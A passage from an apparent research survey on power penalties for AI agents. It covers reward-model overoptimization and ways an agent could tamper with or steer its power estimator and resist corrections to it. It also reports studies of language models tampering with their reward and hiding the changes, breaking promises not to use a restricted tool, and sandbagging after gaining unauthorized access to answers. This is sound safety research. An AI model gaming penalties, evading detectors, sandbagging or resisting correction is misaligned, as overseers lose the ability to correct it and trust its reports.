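The filter does not protect against the selection effect. Taking the administrator credentials does help the maintenance agent do its job, so a plan with an underestimated penalty passes easily. The filter also relies on estimated values. Suppose writing the monitoring program makes the agent worse at its task by 0.02, and the error in the estimated difference from doing nothing has a standard deviation of 0.15. The program would then pass about 45% of the time, and an agent that considered several versions of it would probably find one that passed.

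### Overoptimization of learned reward models

The closest experimental evidence on how accurate a learned score remains under optimization comes from reward models. A reward model is a neural network that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses and then scores new responses. Developers train language models to get high scores from it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the classic experiment in 2022, with models from the GPT-3 generation. Since human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They used its choices to train smaller reward models, the proxies, and then optimized against each proxy. One method was best-of-*n* sampling, in which a language model writes *n* responses and the proxy picks its favorite. The other was reinforcement learning. As optimization continued, the gold reward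 first rose and then fell. For best-of-*n*, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold reward with

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far optimization has moved the responses from the original model's. The gold reward peaks at *d* = α/(2β). Beyond α/β, the responses are worse than with no optimization. The researchers chose this formula using data for *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for *n* up to 60,000.

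Larger proxies and more training data gave better results. Increasing the language model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters didn't make it overoptimize more; both sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is mildly reassuring, but these models sampled and picked responses without deliberately looking for flaws in the proxy, which a planner that understood its own penalty could do.

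If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent noise that was normal or tightly bounded, the gold reward would keep rising with the proxy score, only more slowly. Because the gold reward fell, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise was of another kind or something else was also going wrong.

More recent work has found that the curve doesn't always have this shape. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) of methods that use an imperfect score to select among a model's responses. Depending on the conditions, the true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise.

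Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. They asked how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. With *M* comparisons and a limit *K* on the KL divergence, the gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

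This formula fitted their results closely, with R² between 97% and 99%. When the data are the limit, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about a quarter. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing *K* in line with log *M*. For best-of-*n*, *K* is about log *n* − 1, so the number of responses worth comparing grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons in the training data. If power estimates behave similarly, an agent that searches ten times as many plans would need about ten times as much data. Aouad and colleagues say reward optimization closely resembles choosing among independent normal draws with noisy information, which is also how the maintenance agent chose among its plans.

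Other experiments show that the decline can be severe. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal reasoning with an imperfect reward. On 320 test questions, 141 answers went from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The answers also gained citations, legal jargon and about 86 words each. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small model's reward rose during training while its correctness fell, and in one setting the reward-hacking rate reached 42.6%. In several settings, hacking was more common among the answers whose reward had improved in training. This fits the selection effect, which should make errors most common where optimization has raised the score.

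Optimization can exploit errors in a measure without changing a model's weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports a case from Wahi (2026) in which a prompt change raised a score for the quality of a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had begun to mimic the expected wording but was no more precise at identifying defects. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also finds overoptimization both in methods that train a model and in methods that only select among its outputs.

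These experiments all measured the quality of answers, not power, and a power penalty could be more or less fragile than a reward model. People can read a response and judge whether a reward model scored it correctly. A power penalty scores the difference between two sets of things that the agent could do but mostly never will, so far fewer reliable labels are available for training or checking it. However, the agent has less reason to push the penalty to an extreme, because the penalty can't go below zero and the maintenance agent gains nothing from lowering its estimate unless the plan also earns more reward than the ordinary job. A direct test would repeat the earlier comparison of predicted and attained values on copies of the agent, using plans that the agent picks from increasingly large searches.

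## Influence over the training of the power estimator

A planning agent can exploit the mistakes of a fixed power estimator. If the estimator is still learning, the agent's behavior also affects which mistakes the estimator makes. Any agent that learns from its own experience has some influence of this kind over its training, whether or not it can benefit from it.

### How behavior reaches the estimator

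In the AUP gridworlds, Turner and colleagues had the agent act at random for 4,000 episodes while it learned its auxiliary values. In the remaining 2,000 episodes, it took the action with the highest estimated penalized reward 80% of the time and a random action otherwise. The agent had five actions, so the chance that it would take a given action it didn't prefer fell from 20% to 4%. The chance that it would take a specific sequence of three such actions fell from one in 125 to one in 15,625.

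The agent influenced the power estimator's training without having a motive to do so. Its penalty estimates affected which actions it preferred, and those actions supplied most of the new data about penalties.

If the maintenance agent overestimates the penalty for taking administrator credentials, it will avoid them and seldom discover its mistake. Underestimating the penalty is less safe, and that mistake can persist too. The agent will take the credentials more often, but if it uses its new access only for maintenance, it never reaches the files and servers that matter for the auxiliary goals, so its values for those goals can stay too low.

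The agent's behavior also affects which records the power estimator trains on. Many agents learn from a store that holds a limited number of past steps. If the store holds the latest 10,000 steps and the agent stops using administrator credentials, the store will have no records of their use 10,000 steps later. An estimator in the form of a table would keep its old estimate, but a neural network's estimate can drift as the network trains on other records.

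An agent could also influence the power estimator's training through people's feedback. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that is trained on its user's ratings and may learn to make the user easier to satisfy. Operators who rate how much power an action gave the maintenance agent would rely partly on the agent's own reports, so vague reports could lower the ratings.

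An agent with access to the estimator's code or parameters could change them directly. Training can also change the parameters without such access. Suppose a single network both chooses actions and estimates power, and training adjusts all its parameters to raise the penalized reward. Training can then raise that reward by lowering the estimate, even if the agent gains just as much power. AUP's update rule avoids this problem because it trains each auxiliary Q-function only on targets computed from its own auxiliary goal.

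Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, have a similar worry about world models. Designers could end up with a "convenient" but inaccurate model if they train it badly, give it the wrong level of detail or include the wrong goals. Heitzig and Potham add that any world model used to make decisions will sometimes have to make performative predictions, which affect whether they come true. For example, if the maintenance agent's model predicts that a colleague would refuse a request for access, the agent won't ask, and nobody will find out whether the prediction was right.

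Their robot tries to increase human power, so it would benefit from a model that exaggerates what people can do. An agent with a power penalty would instead benefit from a model that understates how much an action adds to its own abilities.

### Influence and incentive

Uesato and colleagues distinguish an agent's capability to tamper from its incentive to do so. The gridworld agent influenced its data but wasn't trying to lower its penalty. Another agent might benefit greatly from a lower estimate but be unable to cause one.

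In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) define an incentive more exactly. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase the reward it observes. To look for such goals, they draw causal influence diagrams, in which squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds the rewards it is trying to maximize, and circles everything else. Solid arrows show what can affect what, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides.

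Influencing a variable can be an instrumental goal only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. If every path from the variable to a reward passes through the agent's own later decisions, the agent can only want to make the variable more informative.

These diagrams can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing may depend on another. A designer who forgets an arrow may also wrongly conclude that there is no incentive.

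### Changing the reward function

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a gridworld that contains rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the function by stepping on certain squares.

A standard agent adds up the rewards it will observe, and the reward function in force at each later step determines those rewards. Its actions can therefore affect its rewards by changing the reward function. In an environment with rocks and diamonds, its best plan is to make both count as good, then collect both.

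The remedy is to judge every plan by the function in force when the agent makes the plan. If Θ_t is the reward function at time *t* and the agent is planning at time *k*, the objective changes as follows:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

The agent can't gain by rewriting a later function, because later functions no longer determine its plan's score. But they still determine what it will choose to do later, and agents can treat this in two ways.

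One kind of agent takes into account that a new reward function would change its later choices. In the example, it avoids the user and gathers rocks, because a correction would stop it from gathering them. The other kind plans as if it will keep its current reward function, so it has no reason to avoid the user or to change the function itself. It accepts the correction and gathers diamonds.

These mathematical results are about optimal agents. For both kinds of agent, the results assume that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that it scores the state of the world rather than its own future settings. For the agent that anticipates its later choices, Everitt and colleagues also assume that the function carries no information about how the world works.

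### The same analysis for a power estimator

Everitt and colleagues don't analyze power penalties, so what follows is an inference from their results. Let P(s, a; θ) be the scaled penalty that an estimator with parameters θ gives an action. An agent that expects its estimator to change could maximize

$$\sum_{t \ge k}\gamma^{t-k}\big[R(s_t,a_t)-\lambda P(s_t,a_t;\theta_t)\big]$$

The agent's actions can affect θ_t in any of the ways described above, and θ_t affects the agent's reward. Replacing θ_t with θ_k, the parameters at the time of planning, prevents the agent's actions from affecting its reward through θ_t.

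Suppose the maintenance agent knows that somebody will offer it administrator credentials tomorrow. Today it could interfere with the estimator's training so that tomorrow's estimator gives the credentials a penalty of 0.20 instead of 0.75, but it would lose 0.1 in work by doing so. With λ = 1 and no discounting, the plans score as follows.

| Plan | Score with tomorrow's estimator | Score with today's estimator |
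|---|---|---|
| Do the ordinary job | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Take the credentials without interfering | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Interfere, then take the credentials | 0.70 | 0.15 |

Interfering is the best plan if the agent uses tomorrow's estimator and the worst if it uses today's.

Now suppose today's estimator wrongly gives the credentials a penalty of 0.20, and the designers plan to correct it overnight. By today's estimator, taking the credentials would score 0.80, and the ordinary job, which the corrected agent would choose, would score 0.55. An agent that anticipates its own later choices would therefore expect to gain 0.25 by preventing the correction, while an agent that plans as if its estimator would stay the same would expect no such gain. The second design seems clearly better for a power penalty, since designers will probably need to correct the estimator many times.

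The privacy assumption would often fail. If operators read the power estimates and give the agent more freedom when the estimates are low, the agent can benefit from a low estimate even when it judges its plans by the current parameters.

The closest match in the paper to a power estimator is a reward function that takes the agent's beliefs as input instead of its raw observations. This is meant to stop the agent from earning reward by feeding the function false observations. Everitt and colleagues find that if the reward function is fixed and the agent's predictive model is private, an agent that plans as if its model would stay the same has no instrumental goal to influence that model.

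A power estimator that reads the agent's world model could misread it after the model is retrained, even if nobody has tampered with either. Reward functions that read a world model have a similar weakness. For example, one model might represent 90% confidence in a fact as (0.9, 0.1), and its successor might represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function designed for the old model would then encourage the opposite of the intended behavior.

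### Learning that the agent cannot steer

Judging plans by the current function doesn't help the agent prepare for what it will learn later. Another approach lets the agent plan for future learning but requires that it can't steer the result. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two versions of this requirement.

A learning process is unriggable if the agent's actions can't change the average reward function it expects to end up with. It is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine the reward function, so that the agent can only discover it. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess-playing agent should want white or black to win, and the agent will play that color. If it secretly swaps the two goals before the toss, each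 goal still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But the agent benefits from the swap because it then has to lose its games, which is much easier than winning.

Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas in a gridworld where a robot asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. A banker gets a reward of 10 for reaching money, a doctor gets 1 for reaching a stethoscope, and either loses 0.1 per move. The ordinary learner gives the two careers equal weight until it asks a parent, then adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first. The counterfactual learner's goal is the career the mother would have named if the robot had followed a fixed policy of going straight to her, and the researchers treated that goal as correct.

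| What the robot knows in advance | What the ordinary learner does | Score by its own goal | True score | Counterfactual learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker, the father doctor | Asks the mother anyway, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer is equally likely, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

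The second row is the most relevant to a power penalty. The robot can predict the answer, but the answer doesn't count until the robot asks. Similarly, the maintenance agent's world model might predict that a test would reveal how powerful the credentials are, while its separately trained power estimator stays low until somebody runs the test. The agent would then have a reason to avoid the test.

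An estimator that used all the agent's knowledge and updated by the rules of probability wouldn't have this problem. Suppose the penalty for the credentials is equally likely to be 0.20 or 0.75. The average is 0.475, and the agent can't choose a test that it expects to raise or lower that average. The agent would still benefit from running the test. Its best choice without the test is the ordinary job, for 0.55. The test raises the expected value to 0.675, because half the time the agent learns that it can take the credentials for 0.80. A neural network trained on whatever records the agent happened to collect isn't guaranteed to behave like this estimator.

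Designers could imitate the counterfactual learner by training the power estimator only on data from a fixed exploration policy. The first 4,000 episodes in the AUP gridworlds used such a policy. The agent's later choices would not affect the data, but if the fixed policy acts at random, the data will include few administrator logins. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want to keep correcting the estimator therefore can't fully guarantee that the agent can't rig its training.

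### Decoupled feedback

Uesato and colleagues change how the agent collects feedback. At each step, their agent picks one action to carry out and separately picks another to ask about. It learns only from the supervisor's rating of the second action. So if the action it carries out corrupts the feedback, the corruption doesn't reward that action in particular.

The proof takes one line. Let δ(s, k) be the true approval of the action *k* that the agent asks about, and let *c* be the amount that tampering adds to every rating. The average update to the policy is

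$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]$$

The gradient term averages zero, and *c* is independent of *k*, so the corruption disappears on average.

The researchers tested this in a 3D game where an agent collects apples. The feedback is stored as the distance between movable blocks, so the agent can change its own score by pushing the blocks. A network trained with secure rewards gave the approval ratings in place of a person. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent saw ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

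| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
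| Secure reward, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |

Much of the improvement came from training on approval. Agents trained this way choose the action with the best immediate rating, so they have no reason to create opportunities to tamper later. Decoupling cut the remaining tampering by half or more. For the policy-gradient agent, it reduced tampering to the rate of an agent whose feedback was secure.

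The tampering detector caught every episode with tampering when tested on an agent it hadn't seen in training. But when the researchers subtracted its output from the reward, the agent eventually learned a different way to tamper and escaped detection in 46% of episodes. A power estimator that performs well on an ordinary agent might fail in the same way once an agent trains against it.

One could apply decoupling to a power penalty by asking for the estimated power change of an action that the agent isn't about to take. This would remove the benefit of an action that lowers every estimate equally, but not of one that specifically lowers the estimate for credentials, because the proof assumes that the corruption doesn't depend on which action is asked about. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. They also assume accurate approval, which is much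 harder to provide for power than for apples.

### Screening each new record

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns current-function evaluation into a practical learning method. The agent treats every new record as a proposed change to itself. It trains two copies of its networks, one with the new record and one without, and scores the resulting policies with its current reward model and value function, which stay fixed during the comparison. It keeps the record only if including it doesn't lower the score.

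If each policy's score is within ε of its true value, accepting a record can make the resulting policy at most 2ε worse than leaving the record out would. The bound is 2ε because the agent may overestimate one policy by ε and underestimate the other by ε, so two policies whose true values differ by 2ε can appear equal.

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten training runs per task. In one task, a version of the rocks-and-diamonds world, a switch raised the observed reward for rocks to 10 without changing the designers' preference for diamonds. Ordinary learners exploited the faulty rewards. In all seven tasks, the screened agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

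The agent needs to start with records free of such exploits. Without pretraining, it did no better than an ordinary learner in the simplest gridworld, but 300 steps of pretraining were enough in every run. In the gridworlds, it typically trained each copy for 5,000 steps to screen a record. Training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as ordinary training, even though the agent checked only records whose reward differed noticeably from its prediction.

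A simpler method that froze the reward model and kept every record matched the true-reward agent in five of the seven tasks. The screening clearly helped in one of the other two. In the last, a bucket made everything look like watered tomatoes, and the screened agent succeeded only because the researchers gave it an accurate world model for scoring policies. That dependence is a serious limitation for a power estimator, whose errors often come from the world model.

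Screening could also protect a bad estimate. Suppose the maintenance agent wrongly gives the credentials a penalty of 0.20, and a new record shows that they open many more systems than it thought. If the agent trained on this record, it would do the ordinary job, which its current estimates score at 0.55. Without the record, it would take the credentials, which those estimates score at 0.80. The agent would therefore discard the evidence that its penalty was too low. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a poorly calibrated starting evaluator can entrench bad preferences in this way.

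### Tampering by language models

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) was the first to show a language model tampering with its own reward without having been trained to do it. Researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist, and then gave it access to a version of its own training code. The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and hid the change in seven. A model trained only to be helpful never changed its reward in 100,000 trials.

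Training away the flattery greatly reduced the tampering but didn't eliminate it. The setup was artificial, since the researchers told the model it was in training and gave it a private place to plan. The result showed that tampering could emerge from milder cheating, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use.

Later evidence came from more realistic training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, report that Anthropic monitored the training of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes. The fuller paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reviews other cases. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that training models on overt reward hacking made them misbehave more in unrelated situations. Anthropic also described a Claude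 Mythos model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution to avoid looking suspicious.

### Whether trained agents pursue reward

The incentive arguments all assume that the agent tries to increase its reward, an assumption Turner regards as a misconception. In Turner's view, reward is more like a setting for how strongly each experience changes the agent. It reinforces whatever computation led to the rewarded action, and the resulting agent may never represent reward. A maintenance agent trained with a power penalty might lose the habit of taking credentials without forming any goal about what the estimator measures.

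Højmark and colleagues accept that a model can earn high reward without reasoning about reward, but they tested whether models still learn to follow their grader's preferences. They further trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. A difference in behavior between the copies then shows whose preferences the model follows.

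The models were checkpoints from the reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. Copies of an early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time if they had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 24% if they had learned that it rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

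The average over 14 coding tests, where the choice was between harmless styles, showed a similar trend. The gap changed much less when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so reinforcement learning seems to have made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular. The average gap also rose from 33 to 86 points in a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on its tests.

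This evidence is compatible with Turner's claim that training doesn't automatically make reward an agent's goal. The early checkpoint was only weakly sensitive to the grader, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. But the evidence counts against relying on that claim for safety, because ordinary capability training made one model much more willing to follow the grader against its developers. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that motivations similar to reward-seeking are also plausible and carry different risks.

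Even an agent with no interest in reward could learn to tamper with a power estimator. If it happened to do something that lowered its later penalties, training could reinforce that behavior, just as it reinforces useful work. Judging plans by the current estimator wouldn't prevent this, because the agent wouldn't be planning to tamper.

None of these experiments involved a power penalty, but Højmark and colleagues' method could be adapted to one. Researchers could teach one copy of an agent that its power estimator counts administrator credentials as power and another copy that it doesn't, while teaching both that their operators object to them taking the credentials. If only the second copy took the credentials, the agent would be responding to how its power is measured and not to its operators' wishes.

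## Cautious estimates of power under uncertainty

If power estimates are unreliable, designers can make them cautious. For example, if it is unclear how much the administrator credentials would change the maintenance agent's abilities, designers can compute the penalty as if the change would be large. Reinforcement learning has many methods for pessimistic estimation, but most of them lower value estimates, which is the wrong direction for a power penalty.

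### Which direction is cautious

Pessimism in reinforcement learning usually means assuming low reward where data are scarce, so that the agent avoids actions whose value it may have overestimated.

A cautious estimate of a cost is a high one. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* raises cost estimates and lowers reward estimates for unsafe or unfamiliar actions. The method in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) predicts a range of total rewards and total costs for each action, then discards the highest reward predictions and the lowest cost predictions. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) reverses the sign of one term in a method that deliberately underestimates values, so that it overestimates the probability of failure.

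A power penalty is subtracted from reward, so the cautious estimate of the penalty is high. Designers can handle reward and penalty together if they judge each action by its lowest penalized score, R − λ · PENALTY/SCALE, among the world models that fit the data. A low reward and a large change in power both lower that score.

### Bounding a difference

PENALTY is built from differences between Q-values, so lowering every Q-value doesn't increase it. A standard pessimistic method lowers values most for unfamiliar actions. Suppose it subtracts 0.3 from each true value for taking the credentials and leaves the values for the familiar no-op unchanged. The values for taking the credentials become 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6, so PENALTY falls from 1.5 to 0.3. Taking the credentials then scores 0.85, and the agent takes them.

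Raising every value doesn't work either. It would exaggerate an unfamiliar action's gains but hide its losses. It would also raise the no-op value, which makes gains look smaller, as the false forecast of a hand-over did.

The bound has to cover the action and the no-op jointly. Suppose the designers know a lower limit L and an upper limit U for each value. The largest possible change for goal *i* is then

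$$\max\big\{\,U_i(s,a)-L_i(s,\varnothing),\;\; U_i(s,\varnothing)-L_i(s,a)\,\big\}$$

The first term covers gains and the second covers losses. This bound is safe but often far too high, because it can take the two values from different models. Suppose one model puts a goal's value at 0.4 whatever the agent does, and another puts it at 0.6. Under both models the ordinary job changes nothing, yet the formula gives a change of 0.2 for the job and even for doing nothing.

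It is better to calculate the differences within each model *m* and then take the highest total:

$$\overline{\text{PENALTY}}(s,a)=\max_m \sum_i \left|Q_i^m(s,a)-Q_i^m(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

Errors that a model makes in both values now cancel, and the no-op's penalty is zero again. SCALE also needs a cautious estimate, because overestimating it weakens the penalty. If SCALE is uncertain too, designers can divide by each model's own SCALE before taking the maximum.

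### Combining five estimates

Designers often get several estimates from an ensemble, a group of networks trained to estimate the same quantity from different random starting points. Suppose five networks estimate PENALTY for taking the credentials at 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 1.1 and 1.6. For the ordinary job, they estimate 0.05, 0.1, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2. SCALE stays at 2.0 and λ at 1.

| Estimate used | PENALTY, credentials | PENALTY, ordinary job | Score, credentials | Score, ordinary job |
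|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Mean | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | 1.30 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Mean of the two highest | 1.35 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Highest | 1.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

If the agent uses the mean estimate, it takes the credentials, which score 0.57 against 0.54 for the ordinary job. If it uses the maximum, it does the ordinary job, which scores 0.50 against 0.20 for the credentials. The true value for the credentials is 1.5, so only the highest estimate is close.

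Safe reinforcement learning uses all three cautious rules. Wu and colleagues add *k* standard deviations to the mean of their cost estimates. In the example, any *k* above about 0.15 stops the agent from taking the credentials, and the ordinary job still beats doing nothing until *k* reaches about 21. This range of *k* is wide because the networks nearly agree about the familiar job. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) uses the maximum estimate. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) averages over the most dangerous part of the range of estimates (conditional value at risk), because a single network can be overconfident where data are sparse.

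*BCPPO* (2026) penalizes actions on which its cost networks disagree. It treats this disagreement as a sign of sensitivity to the training data and the learning process. Disagreement doesn't directly measure danger, nor does it measure randomness in the environment, and the method comes with no safety guarantee.

The agent could also ask an operator when the estimates disagree. Their standard deviation is 0.44 for the credentials and 0.05 for the ordinary job, so a threshold of 0.2 would send only the credentials decision to the operator. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, warn that a person watching an agent may not recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never choose those actions themselves. It may therefore be safer for the operator to choose the next action than to approve the agent's choice.

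### The worst case over plausible models

A planning agent can carry its uncertainty through a whole plan. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, define a set of plausible models, whose predictions stay within a certain distance of the agent's main model. Ideally the agent would find the plausible model with the highest future cost, but that search is intractable. They replace it with an upper bound that charges for uncertainty at every step:

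$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\kappa\,\|\sigma(s_t,a_t)\|\big)\right]$$

Here *c* is the ordinary cost, σ is the model's uncertainty about the next state, and κ sets the level of caution. The uncertainty penalties add up across steps, so a plan with ten unfamiliar steps looks worse than a plan with one. If the cost so far plus this estimate reaches the safety budget, the agent hands control to an older, more cautious policy. The maintenance agent's fallback might be a policy that uses only the ordinary account.

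Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar charge and prove that, with high probability, any policy that satisfies the inflated cost limit is also safe in the real environment. For an environment with |S| states and |A| actions, the uncertainty term after *n* tries of an action in a given state is

$$u=\sqrt{\frac{|S|}{8n}\,\ln\frac{4|S||A|}{\delta}}$$

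where δ is the permitted chance of failure. With 64 states, four actions and δ at 0.05, *u* falls to 0.1 only after about 7,900 tries of every action in every state. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this can be so cautious that no policy satisfies the limit. In practice they use κ/√n, or the uncertainty of an ensemble for larger environments, and adjust κ after each episode. They raise κ if the real cost was over the limit and lower it if the cost was under.

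Designers can't apply that adjustment directly to a power penalty. An episode shows how often a robot went too fast, but not how well the maintenance agent could have pursued four goals it never tried to achieve. Designers would have to tune κ with tests on copies of the agent.

### Experiments with cautious costs

All the experiments in this line of work tested cautious estimates of ordinary costs, such as collisions, and none measured power. Earlier results had shown that agents tend to underestimate these costs.

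Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested their critic, the network that estimates the chance of failure, on five simulated robot tasks. In one, an arm had to push a block without toppling it. Before each step, the agent sampled actions until it found one with an estimated chance of failure below a threshold. It had up to 50% fewer failures in training than earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better task rewards. An agent with an ensemble-based critic also reduced its failures to near zero, but later in training. Stricter thresholds reduced failures and slowed learning. Some failures remained even at a threshold of zero, because the critic was inaccurate early on and could learn to predict failures only from examples of them.

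Wu and colleagues varied the level of caution. With *k* = 0, their agent broke the cost limit much more often, and on two tasks it never learned to stay within the limit. A very high *k* limited the reward. They also tried the full method on a real advertising platform, where the bidding policy could change only once a week. In the fourth week, the method missed advertisers' targets 17% of the time, compared with 20% to 23% for four other methods, and brought in more revenue.

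Ma and colleagues ran tests in 100 random gridworlds. Their adaptive method earned close to the best possible reward and none of its training policies broke the limit, while every fixed κ led to violations. They then trained a simulated running robot with a speed limit, in episodes of 1,000 steps.

| Method | Training episodes | Return | Cost (limit 152) | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
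| Adaptive caution | 100 | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000 | 1,437 | 151 | 108 |
| FOCOPS | 1,000 | 1,591 | 160 | 203 |

The two comparison methods learn without a world model and need more data, so caution doesn't explain the whole gap. Neither had broken the limit after 100 episodes, but only because neither had learned to run. Comparing values of κ is more informative. With κ at 0 or 0.1, the robot often broke the limit, and with κ at 10 it barely learned the task. On a harder racing task, where the car was never supposed to skid, even the adaptive method broke the limit in 93 of 200 episodes.

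Wendl and colleagues report better results with a safe fallback policy. Their agent stayed within its safety limits throughout training on five simulated tasks. It also did so on a real remote-controlled car that had to get past three tires, where it eventually earned about twice the fallback policy's reward. The safety proof assumes that the true environment is among the plausible models and that the fallback policy is safe.

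Kwon and colleagues added a cautious check to an agent that had finished training, and compared it with the same agent without the check. After a short settling-in period, the check raised the return in four of five environments and matched or lowered the cost in all five. In the fifth, another running robot, cost fell by 81% but return fell by 39%. The world model's predictions were also least accurate there, which Kwon and colleagues consider a plausible explanation. If so, caution will greatly reduce return in a company's network, which is much harder to predict than a simulated robot.

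### Pessimism about unprecedented events

Cohen and Hutter ask what pessimism could achieve for an agent with unlimited computing power. Their agent assigns a probability to each of a large set of world models and updates these probabilities as it learns. At each step, it takes the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, say 95%. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models.

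Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it also has a mentor, who can choose an action for it. The agent defers to the mentor when its worst-case value is zero, or when the mentor would do much better according to a randomly drawn guess about the world and the mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring falls towards zero.

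Their main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened, such as the first use of administrator credentials. Consider a model that matches the real world exactly until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation can count against this model before E happens. If β is high enough, the model stays in the set, and causing E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent will therefore choose something else or defer to the mentor. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

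$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

Here w(μ) is the probability the agent initially gives to the true model, and *c_E* is the initial probability of the zero-reward model relative to the true one. If w(μ) is 0.01 and *c_E* is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.9999999. Having the mentor choose every action for a long initial period would help, because it raises the probability of the true model.

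This approach uses the usual pessimism about reward, so the agent doesn't have to measure power and nobody has to define a harmful event in advance. But the theorem assumes that the true environment is among the agent's models, that actual rewards always stay above some positive minimum, and that a program with limited time and memory could recognize the harmful event from the agent's history and next action. The calculation is intractable for any rich set of models, and the performance results don't establish how long learning takes.

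The protection also covers only the first occurrence of an event. Suppose the mentor once uses the administrator credentials for a legitimate repair and rewards continue. This refutes the model that predicted zero reward, so the agent may then use the credentials itself. A narrower event, such as using them to read payroll files, could still be unprecedented. However, if the agent's starting probabilities favor simple models, *c_E* will be smaller for events that take longer to describe, so the guarantee will be weaker for them.

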